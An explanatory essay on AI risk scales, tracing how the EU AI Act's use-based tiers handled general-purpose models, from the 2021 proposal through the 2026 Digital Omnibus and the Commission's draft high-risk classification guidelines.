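# Whether a single risk scale can cover both narrow AI tools and general-purpose agents

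## What a risk scale is, and what "one scale for all AI" could mean

A risk scale for artificial intelligence sorts AI systems by how much harm they might do, so that the strictest rules apply to the riskiest systems. Governments write such scales into law, and the companies that train the largest models have drawn up their own. Much of the guidance on building these scales assumes that a system has a single job. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate models that can draft a contract, debug software and explain a chemistry paper. Whether one scale can cover both single-purpose and general-purpose systems depends partly on what "risk" and "scale" mean, and both words have more than one meaning in this field.

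### Hazard, exposure and risk

Swimming, an example Michigan State University uses to teach about risk, illustrates the basic terms. A lake is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, even if nobody goes near it. Exposure is people's contact with the hazard, including how many of them swim, how often and how far out. Probability is how likely a given harm is, and severity is how bad it would be, from a swallowed mouthful of water to a death. Risk combines probability and severity. A lifeguard lowers the risk without changing the hazard, and a fence lowers it by reducing exposure.

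Risk depends on the manner of exposure as well as the amount. *Hazard and Risk*, from Canada's national centre for workplace safety (CCOHS), lists how a person is exposed to a substance as one of the factors, for instance by breathing it in or through the skin. The same holds for software. A model is the same hazard on a laboratory's own server as in a popular phone app, but the exposure is very different.

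A scale also has to specify whether its probabilities are per use, per person or per system, because the choice can change how systems rank. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. That is a small risk per conversation, but at a billion conversations a week it adds up to a thousand pieces of dangerous advice a week.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, the same two parts as in the lake example (European Commission, *Article 3*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, instead treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, gains included, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, considers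 only harm. A company working from ISO 31000 could reasonably rank a costly lawsuit above a minor injury, which a safety regulator could not do.

### Ranking and measurement

A ranking shows that A is worse than B, while a measurement also shows how much worse, for instance ten times. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) takes this distinction from Stevens's classification of scales. School grades and places in a race are ordinal, meaning that they only have an order. Weights, distances and probabilities are on a ratio scale, where it makes sense to add, multiply and divide.

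A ranking is enough to decide which system to inspect first, and it can show whether a system lies above or below a chosen line. But it doesn't show how large each risk is, so it can't support the conclusion that two medium risks add up to a high one, or that halving the worst risk does more good than removing the third-worst.

People do arithmetic on ranks anyway. A common method scores probability and severity as 1, 2 or 3, for "low", "medium" and "high", and multiplies the scores. A risk with high probability and low severity then gets 3 and ranks below a risk that is medium on both, which gets 4. But the numbers are only labels. If the same three levels are labelled 1, 2 and 5, the first risk gets 5 and ranks above the second, although neither risk has changed.

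Krisper borrows a worse case from earlier work by Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard, has a risk matrix that rates each hazard by its frequency class and severity class. Both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency class, but the small spill counts as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical, so the small leak scores "medium" and the large one "high". Over a week, however, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the large one loses 10. The 160-fold difference in spill size affects the score, but the 840-fold difference in frequency does not, because both frequencies fall in the same class.

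Krisper concludes that assessors should abandon risk matrices and work with quantities. The example doesn't justify going that far for AI. The error came from sorting values into coarse boxes before combining them, and a ranking based on the weekly totals would have been correct. Fuel is also easy to weigh, while it is much harder to measure how often a chatbot gives real help to a poisoner. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed severity gives a figure no better justified than a rank. Krisper proposes using ranges and probability distributions instead of single figures, which shows the uncertainty but doesn't supply the missing data.

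### Tools, models, systems and agents

A narrow tool is an AI system built for one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking web search results. A general-purpose model is a trained model that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. ChatGPT is a general-purpose system because it serves many purposes.

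An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps using tools such as a browser, email or code. The European Commission says in its FAQ on the AI Act that agents typically contain a general-purpose model and are not a separate category under the Act.

A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it in its own work. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the example of a developer of a CV-screening tool as the provider and a bank that uses the tool as the deployer. The provider also states the system's intended purpose, which EU law defines as the use given in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

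Suppose the developer of the CV tool didn't train its own model, but bought access to a general-purpose one and built software around it that ranks job applications. The product is a narrow tool, but the same model may also run a chatbot, a programming agent and another firm's customer-service line. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers market general-purpose products for uses including recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Because a narrow product can contain a general-purpose model, the designer of a risk scale has to decide which of the two to grade.

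Sources disagree about where narrow AI ends and general-purpose AI begins. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt models of this kind to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing small peptides. The European Commission's guidelines, as summarised in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, define a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. They exclude specialised models for transcription or weather forecasting, even above that threshold. A model that outputs only molecular structures would seem to be excluded too. A scale with one procedure for narrow systems and another for general ones would therefore treat the same biology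 model differently depending on which definition it used.

### Three meanings of "a single scale"

Someone who asks for a single scale for all AI may be asking for any of these:

1. One order of ranking. For any two AI systems, an assessor can say which is riskier, or that they tie.
2. One unit of measurement. The risk of every system comes out as an amount of the same thing, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage per year.
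3. One ladder of legal duties. Every system lands on a rung, and each rung carries fixed obligations, from none at the bottom to a ban at the top.

Risks measured in a common unit can also be ranked, but a ranking doesn't require a common unit or have to be used in law. A panel of engineers might agree that software controlling the gates of a dam is riskier than a spam filter, and rank a hundred more systems between the two, without knowing how many times riskier one is than the next.

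*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes a good way towards a unit of risk, with no legal duties attached. It sets out six levels of severity, from small disruptions to threats to whole societies. The levels are based on numbers of deaths, which the method converts into equivalent amounts of money and job losses. (Whether such different harms belong on one scale is a separate dispute.) The scale covers only severity, so an assessor still has to combine it with probability to get risk. The level numbers are only ranks, although they are based on death counts. Severity rises faster and faster from one level to the next, so a harm at level 4 is far more than twice as bad as one at level 2.

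A ladder of duties does not need a unit of risk or a complete ranking of risks. Surgeons and airline pilots both need a licence, and nobody has had to work out which job is more dangerous. Similarly, a legislature could require outside audits of both hiring tools and the most capable general-purpose models, each for its own reasons, and so place them on the same rung without comparing them. Existing law already uses more than one basis for regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, describes the Act as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

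These differences determine what an argument about "one scale" can prove. Even if unfair rejection for a job and death by poisoning can't be measured in the same unit, a single set of tiered duties may still work for both. A law that runs smoothly with four tiers is evidence that officials can apply such duties, but not that the systems in a given tier are equally risky.

### What a scale is for

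The most basic use of a risk scale is to decide which systems get scrutiny. Regulators cannot examine every AI system, and most do not need examining. When the Commission was preparing its proposal for the AI Act, the estimate was that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements under it. Deciding which systems to examine takes only a rough ranking, or even a single cutoff.

A scale also lets outsiders compare systems. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, report that organisations have taken divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches to sorting advanced AI by risk. They argue that this makes it difficult to see the overall risk and how much each system and developer contributes to it. If every company used the same ordered categories, an outsider could tell whose model ranked higher. But to work out each company's share of the total, the outsider would have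 to add risks together, which requires more than a ranking.

The third use is to set limits in advance. Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers as categories based on expected harm (each possible harm weighted by its probability) that determine beforehand which safeguards apply at each level. Limits should be set early because a company with a finished model and a launch date has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable. They also need to be tied to a fixed level of risk. A rule that restricted the riskiest tenth of systems would still restrict only that tenth if every system became twice as dangerous.

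It is less clear what quantity should define the fixed point. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare risk thresholds, which limit risk itself, with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which stricter safeguards begin. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to define how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. On this view, people care about risk but check capability day to day, so the scale's usefulness depends on how well the capability thresholds reflect risk.

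### Four systems to place

Any scale for all AI has to find a place for systems as unlike as the following four.

The first is a tool that ranks job applications. Its purpose is known, and so are the people exposed to it (everyone who applies). The typical harm is that a qualified person loses the chance of a job, which is serious but not fatal. A systematic fault in the tool can repeat this harm thousands of times before anyone notices.

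A protein-design tool is also built for one family of tasks. It proposes sequences for new proteins, and biologists use such tools to search for drugs and industrial enzymes. It has far fewer users than a popular chatbot, and nearly all of them use it for legitimate purposes. People worry that someone might use it to design a toxin, which is unlikely for any one user but could cause extremely severe harm.

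A general chatbot helps people with homework, tax forms, code and grief, and its provider cannot list in advance everything they will ask of it. The harm it does depends heavily on who uses it and what they do with the answers.

The last system runs the same chatbot's model as an agent that can use email and a browser, and write and execute code. The model has not changed, so any difference in risk must come from the tools and the freedom to use them. Bengio and colleagues hold that agents pose greater risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. For example, a user can read and delete a foolish email that the chatbot drafts, but the agent may send the email before the user sees it.

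## How general-purpose models broke the EU's use-based tiers

The European Union's first legal risk scale for AI was much better suited to tools that rank job applications than to chatbots. The European Commission set out the scale's tiers in the first draft of the AI Act, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected Parliament both amend the Commission's drafts and must agree on the final text. Before agreeing on the AI Act, they added a second set of rules for general-purpose models alongside the Commission's tiers.

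### The tiers and the product law behind them

The Commission divided uses of AI into three levels of risk: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. It proposed banning a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and subliminal manipulation likely to cause harm. Providers could sell high-risk systems if they first verified that the systems met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Commission asked only that people be told they are talking to a machine or looking at a generated picture. It now presents the systems under this disclosure rule as a separate level, which is why current descriptions of the Act have four levels.

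All of these tiers are use-based, meaning that a system's tier depends on what it is for. The Commission took this method from EU product safety law. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) illustrates it with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is meant for roads and another if it is meant for dams. Purpose matters in consumer law too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions with a height limit.

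The AI Act takes a system's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, from the provider's own documents, so the provider does much to settle the tier. Article 6 then offers two routes to the high-risk label. One is for AI that serves as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device. The other is for stand-alone systems whose purpose appears on a list, Annex III. For the tool that ranks job applications, the second route runs as follows:

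1. The provider states in its documents that the tool ranks job applicants.
2. Annex III lists recruitment and selection under the heading of employment, so the tool is high-risk.
3. The high-risk requirements now apply, and their content depends on the purpose too. The tool must be accurate enough for ranking applicants, and its data must suit the people it will rank.
4. The provider checks the tool against the requirements, registers it in an EU database and puts it on the market.

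Nobody estimates how likely a particular recruitment tool is to do harm, or how much. The drafters made that judgement once, for recruitment tools as a class, when they wrote the list. This makes the scheme cheap to run and fairly predictable, since a provider can usually find its tier by reading the rules. But the scheme works only for purposes that somebody anticipated. The Commission restricted Annex III to systems whose risks had already appeared or were likely to appear soon, and gave itself the power to add new uses only within the areas already on the list.

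There were eight such areas, from education to border control. Boine and Rolnick's table of the original list has 21 uses, and in 18 of them the system helps decide whether someone gets a service or can exercise a right. They trace this view of AI to the scandals of the late 2010s, above all the one over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It scored defendants on half a dozen facts about them, and the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants. Bias in such software was one of the few concrete examples of harm in the White Paper that the Commission published in February 2020 to prepare the law.

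An intended purpose describes a tool like COMPAS well, because the tool has one job and officials use it on a known group of people. But OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission's proposal. Boine and Rolnick attribute the proposal's omission of such models to path dependence, since the Commission had laid out its approach in the White Paper and kept to it.

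### What happens when the product has no single purpose

The provider of a language model can truthfully say that it generates text, which is not a use listed in Annex III. The model therefore avoids the high-risk label, even though a school could use it to grade exams and a bank could use it to assess borrowers, both of which are listed. Boine and Rolnick cite an experiment in which researchers got a language model to reproduce COMPAS's scores. A general-purpose model can thus do the job that shaped the high-risk list and still be placed in the lowest tier because of how its provider describes it.

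A cautious provider might try to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, but they assume that the system has a known purpose. The Commission wanted providers to remove risks through design, as far as possible, and to choose data that fit the people on whom the system would be used. A model that grades school-leavers in Finland needs different data and tests from one that sorts emergency calls in Naples. The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it for either task, and has limited control over what customers do once they have access.

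Boine and Rolnick conclude that the provider cannot comply, partly because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses. This slightly overstates the problem for the high-risk requirements, which apply only to the 21 listed uses. A large developer could run tests for all 21, but it could not test for each buyer's own applicants, pupils or callers, or for how each buyer's staff will treat the output, and the requirements depend on those details.

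That leaves the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to a listed use (the 2021 draft calls it the "user"). The deployer knows what it will use the model for, but it didn't build the model. To comply, it would need access to the training data to check whether they represent its own population, and enough technical information to write the required documentation. In most cases it would also have to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). Boine and Rolnick point out that the likely deployers are mostly schools, courts, emergency services and other local public bodies, which rarely have the staff for this. They expected that many deployers would either break the law or not use general-purpose models for high-risk tasks.

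The tiers still work for a company that buys access to a model and builds a recruitment tool on it. That tool has a specific purpose, and the company is an ordinary provider, although it depends on the model's developer for information. The tiers fail for the model itself and for a chatbot that people can use for almost anything.

Boine and Rolnick also object that general-purpose systems cause harms the list doesn't cover. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that a chatbot invented, but the entry on justice covers AI that helps judicial authorities, not lawyers. Legislators could fix that by adding an entry. It would be harder to cover another of the paper's examples, in which ChatGPT falsely accused an American radio host of embezzlement. The only "use" there was answering a question, and adding that to the list would put every chatbot in the high-risk tier.

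### The Council changes its mind twice

The Council of the EU's first answer was a partial compromise text of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, in which the Slovenian presidency added an Article 52a on general-purpose systems. It provided that such systems have no intended purpose in the law's sense, and that selling or using one should not in itself trigger any duties. This was consistent with a scale that ranks purposes, because a system without a purpose has no place on it. Whoever used the system for a listed purpose would count as its provider, an idea that survives in Article 25 of the final Act. But this gave the duties to the party least able to examine the model.

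In May 2022, under the French presidency, the Council reversed its position. Providers of general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk purposes would now have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data governance and technical documentation. Providers would be exempt only if they explicitly ruled out all high-risk uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to use this exemption, because the list of high-risk uses was short and specific enough to copy into the terms of use. Such a clause would have changed the model's intended purpose on paper but not what it could do, and only enforcement could have stopped customers from ignoring it.

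On 27 September 2022, BSA (2022), a trade association for business software companies, and nine other associations urged the EU institutions to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", and harm open-source development in Europe. The argument about the risk-based approach holds if risk comes only from uses, because a duty that applies to every use would then be unrelated to risk. It is much weaker if some of the risk comes from how the developer trained the model, because a school or bank using the model cannot correct that afterwards.

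By November 2022 the Council had reached a compromise that postponed the decision. Some of the high-risk duties would apply to general-purpose systems, but only once a later legal act had specified how, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The Council formally adopted this text on 6 December, when ChatGPT was already public (Council of the EU, 2022). Boine and Rolnick write instead that OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the adoption, but the difference matters little because the governments had settled the wording before they could see what the chatbot would do.

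### ChatGPT and the Parliament's text

Academics and interest groups had pointed out the gap in the law in 2021, and the Council had been arguing about it for a year before ChatGPT's release, though accounts of this history often credit ChatGPT with revealing it. ChatGPT made the problem much harder to postpone. The Parliament was the last of the three institutions to fix its position, and the one it adopted in June 2023 differed sharply from the Council's.

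The Parliament distinguished general-purpose systems from foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It placed duties directly on the providers of foundation models. They would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with the help of independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
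- use only data that they had examined for suitability and possible bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- write documentation from which the companies building on the model could meet their own duties; and
- register the model in the EU database.

For models that generate text, images or video, the Parliament added further duties, such as publishing a summary of the copyrighted training data. All these duties applied regardless of how the model was later used. The Parliament also kept the use-based tiers and lengthened the high-risk list, adding systems intended to influence elections.

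Boine and Rolnick preferred this version to the earlier ones but doubted that providers could comply with all of it. They argued that nobody knew how to make a large model predictable, because nobody could test every input in every context or trace in detail how the model arrives at an output. They also argued that the law's reliance on self-assessment gave companies a reason to underreport risk, because a company that reported more risk than a competitor with a similar model would take longer to reach the market.

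The three institutions then negotiated a common text. On 27 November 2023, DOT Europe and other technology associations repeated the industry's argument in a joint statement, *AI Act*, that the rules should depend on how risky a use is, not on the technology behind it. The negotiators reached a deal in December that kept rules for models. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

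### Systems by risk, models by capability

The final Act applies the use-based tiers to AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and sets rules for the models themselves in a separate chapter.

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition is based on what a model can do and doesn't mention its intended purpose, whereas the Parliament's 2023 wording referred to what the developer designed a foundation model to do.

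"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines rely mainly on a threshold of 10²³ training operations. Developers can count these operations and even estimate the total before training begins. But the count doesn't measure how many tasks a model can do, so the guidelines add a condition about the kind of output and exclude some specialised models that exceed the threshold.

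The European Parliament's research service describes the Act as regulating systems by risk and models by capability. "Risk" here refers to the tier a system falls into, mostly because of its purpose, rather than to a measured probability and severity. "Capability" refers both to the generality that brings a model under the rules and to the especially high capability that puts some models in an upper class. The Act presumes a model has such high capability if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. It calls models in this class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so it uses "risk" for both systems and models, but with different meanings. No provision ranks these models above or below high-risk systems.

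A single product can fall under both sets of rules. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a large language model and sells it to a bank. The model's developer must follow the rules for general-purpose models, the software firm those for providers of high-risk systems, and the bank those for deployers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this division partly by what each party controls. The developer chooses the training data and the architecture, while the bank decides who uses the tool, what goes into it and whether a person checks the result.

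This division fixes the weakness of the Council's first text, which placed the duties on organisations that knew little about the model. A model's developer must now give the companies that build on it the information they need to comply. Teichmann notes that the arrangement depends heavily on the quality and completeness of that information. He also describes uncertainty over when fine-tuning makes a company the provider of a new model, for example when a start-up trains an open model further for legal advice. He considers clearer guidance on this threshold urgent.

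### What applies now

The EU brought the Act into application in stages and has since delayed the largest of them. The change came in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. With its amendments, the main dates are these:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work |
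| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; those with models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
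| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due on 2 August 2027 |

The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise them. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament, and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and points providers to a code of practice instead, so the rules for models could start without standards.

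As a result, the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added last, apply before the high-risk requirements that the Commission designed first. In December 2026 the developer of a large language model has duties under the Act, while the provider of a recruitment tool has another year before the high-risk requirements apply. A high-risk system that reaches the market before then must meet those requirements only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

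The newest ban combines a use-based test with one based on what a system can produce. Providers may not sell a system intended to produce the forbidden images. They also may not sell one whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has adequate safeguards. A general image generator can fail this second test even if its provider never intended or advertised that use. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of producing such images, so a company may still use an unsafe generator to draw furniture.

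## The case for ranking systems by their use

The EU struggled with general-purpose models because it was trying to find one tier for a whole product. A defender of use-based ranking can answer that the scale should rank uses instead, such as choosing which applicants a bank will interview or writing a birthday poem. A simple formula, a specialised tool and a chatbot can all help choose applicants, and each gets the same tier when it does. A chatbot is therefore ranked separately for each of its uses. On this view, one scale covers all AI because nobody has to compare a narrow system with a general one directly.

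### Harm depends on the setting

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, provides much of the reasoning for ranking systems by their use. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. The essay is about how fast AI will change society and who will control it, and it doesn't defend any particular set of tiers. But if its argument is right, someone who examines only the model will miss most of the risk.

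One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a hospital software company. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This made sepsis easy to predict in past records, but a tool meant to warn doctors early has to work before they prescribe treatment.

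Simple technology can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 applications in which organisations make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for instance in criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these use decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables. A ranking by technical capability would put them near the bottom, although a mistake could cause someone to lose their liberty or custody of a child.

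The same technology can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two tools that write job descriptions, and the same language model could run both. The first works from a list of tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already chosen, and the Commission would exempt it from the high-risk requirements. The second decides which qualifications the job needs. The Commission would class it as high-risk because that choice affects who can get the job.

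The exemption comes from Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which keeps duties proportionate within the listed uses. A provider can claim it for a system that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- looks for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
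- prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A system that profiles people can never qualify. Industry bodies want the same restraint applied to general-purpose products. Responding to a Commission consultation before the draft appeared, the software trade association BSA argued that intended purpose must remain the key factor, and warned that treating all flexible or multi-use AI as inherently high-risk would create unnecessary costs and legal uncertainty.

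Ranking by use also suits existing regulators, most of which already specialise in a field. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices in the United States. In banking, a use-based law can fit around existing rules. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the Commission would usually exclude from the high-risk category AI that calculates a bank's exposure to loan losses under existing capital rules, but it would include a system that scores the same borrowers' creditworthiness. A banking supervisor understands that difference better than an office that specialises in AI models.

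In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that the pace of its effects would depend more on human and organisational change. That gives regulators a reason to watch how organisations use AI, but it doesn't show that a model's capabilities are irrelevant to risk. The sepsis tool and the 50 predictive applications don't show that either. They are single-purpose tools, like COMPAS, and use-based tiers already suit them. A chatbot that its provider sells for almost any use is a harder test for those tiers.

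### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, and took comments until 23 July. They explain how the Commission interprets the high-risk category, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis of the draft's rules on elections, gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final version. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December, so the May text remains the best guide to its thinking.

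Paragraph 12 covers systems with many purposes. The European Commission looks at everything the provider has written about a system, including its contracts, instructions, technical documents and advertisements. If these present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. A clause in the terms of service that forbids those uses is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

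DLA Piper describes this rule as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It discusses the rule in connection with Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey, an AI platform for lawyers. The rule is stricter than both early Council texts, which would have exempted such systems or let providers opt out in their instructions.

Capability also matters under paragraph 12, where the European Commission applies the presumption particularly when high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. A chatbot too weak to compare two CVs would therefore be more likely to avoid the high-risk tier than a strong one advertised in the same way. So ranking systems by their use still requires some knowledge of what they can do.

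### Who carries the duties under Article 25

Article 25 determines when a company that didn't build a system takes on its provider's duties. The European Commission summarises three cases:

1. The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result. This includes general-purpose systems.

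If the provider of a writing assistant rules out recruitment as a use in all its materials, and a bank uses the assistant to rank job applicants anyway, the bank has changed the intended purpose and must meet the high-risk requirements itself. The use-based view makes the bank responsible because it chose the use and can stop it, while the provider may not know about it.

The result seems different if the provider excluded no uses. Under paragraph 12, recruitment would have been part of the assistant's purpose from the start, and the assistant would already have been high-risk. The bank would not have changed that purpose, so the third case would not apply. The provider would keep its duties, and the bank would have only a deployer's duties.

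BSA rejects this division. In its reply to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA argues that a customer who puts a general-purpose system to any high-risk use changes the system's purpose. The customer would then always carry the provider's duties. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 12, since a use can't both be part of the original purpose and change it.

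DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, also asked the Commission to clarify who is responsible for what along the supply chain. The digital rights group CDT Europe wants guidance on when deployers become providers, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### Does every chatbot become high-risk?

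One worry about paragraph 12 is that it will put nearly every general-purpose system in the high-risk tier. In *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, Smith (2026) reads the passage as the title suggests and concludes that it changes what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants. A chatbot for families and one for courts could then both share a tier with the recruitment tool. A chatbot's tier would also be the same whether one in a thousand customers used it for hiring or half of them did.

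BSA goes further, arguing that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose systems. This is an exaggeration, because a provider can still avoid the high-risk tier by consistently excluding high-risk uses. The Commission gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that stays outside the high-risk category for elections because it refuses to give voting advice. But a provider has to take deliberate steps to stay out of the tier.

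Defenders can reply that the rule still separates products by the uses for which providers offer them. A company that sells its chatbot to recruitment departments gets the duties that come with recruitment, while a company that turns recruiters away does not. This is a reasonable way to allocate responsibility but a weaker way to rank risk, since both companies might use the same model and have equally careless customers.

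Fewer chatbots may also end up in the high-risk tier than BSA fears. A provider can't test its chatbot on every customer's own pupils or applicants, so excluding the high-risk uses would often be cheaper than trying to comply. As more providers do this, fewer chatbots will be high-risk, and the scale will depend more on whether those uses are really excluded.

### Exclusions that exist only on paper

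Excluding high-risk uses can lower a system's tier and also shift the provider's legal duties. If a customer ignores the exclusion, Article 25 of the EU AI Act passes those duties to the customer. The original provider must normally give the customer information and technical access, but Article 25(2) lifts that obligation if the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The customer could then be fully responsible for a system it can't inspect.

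Paragraph 12 stops a company from advertising a chatbot to recruiters while banning recruitment in the small print, but the company could still ban recruitment everywhere and do nothing to prevent it. A recruiter could then paste 50 CVs into the chatbot and ask for the best five. The recruiter's employer might legally have become the provider of a high-risk system, but probably nobody outside the office would know.

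BSA wants authorities to consider contractual limits when they classify a system, and asks for examples of limits that would be sufficient. It points out that providers may have little control over, or even knowledge of, what customers do. That is a good reason not to hold a provider responsible for every use, but also a reason to doubt a scale that relies on contracts, because a provider can't enforce a ban on uses it doesn't know about.

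The European Commission's treatment of elections suggests a better test. AI intended to influence how people vote is high-risk, but the Commission would not count a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if it has sufficient safeguards, such as offering only neutral facts about elections. An official can check this by asking the chatbot whom to vote for. The European Partnership for Democracy infers that a chatbot without such safeguards could count as a voting-advice tool, but complains that the Commission's draft doesn't state this rule clearly. It asks the Commission to specify which safeguards would be enough.

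The Commission could apply the same test to other listed uses. A provider that excluded recruitment would have to show that its chatbot refuses to rank applicants, or that it detects and blocks customers who use it for this. That would make a false exclusion easier to expose. It would also mean classifying a system partly by how it behaves rather than by its intended purpose alone.

### Harms that belong to no listed use

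A system also stays out of the high-risk tier if its harm doesn't match any purpose on the list. A social network's recommender system may show people political posts among other content. The European Commission accepts that such a system can influence political opinions, but would not class it as high-risk, because its purpose is not to influence votes. Someone who cares about the effect on an election has little reason to care whether it was intended.

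Critics disagree about whether the draft is too broad or too narrow. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly. CDT Europe, as reported by CADE, finds several exclusions too generous, including some in education, welfare and migration. Both can be right, since the Commission can interpret a listed use broadly while exempting too many systems within it. Neither a broader interpretation nor narrower exclusions would help with a harm that falls outside the list.

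One reply is that the AI Act doesn't have to cover everything. For election manipulation, the European Commission points to the EU's separate laws on online platforms and political advertising. The Commission also reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it, but only within the eight existing areas.

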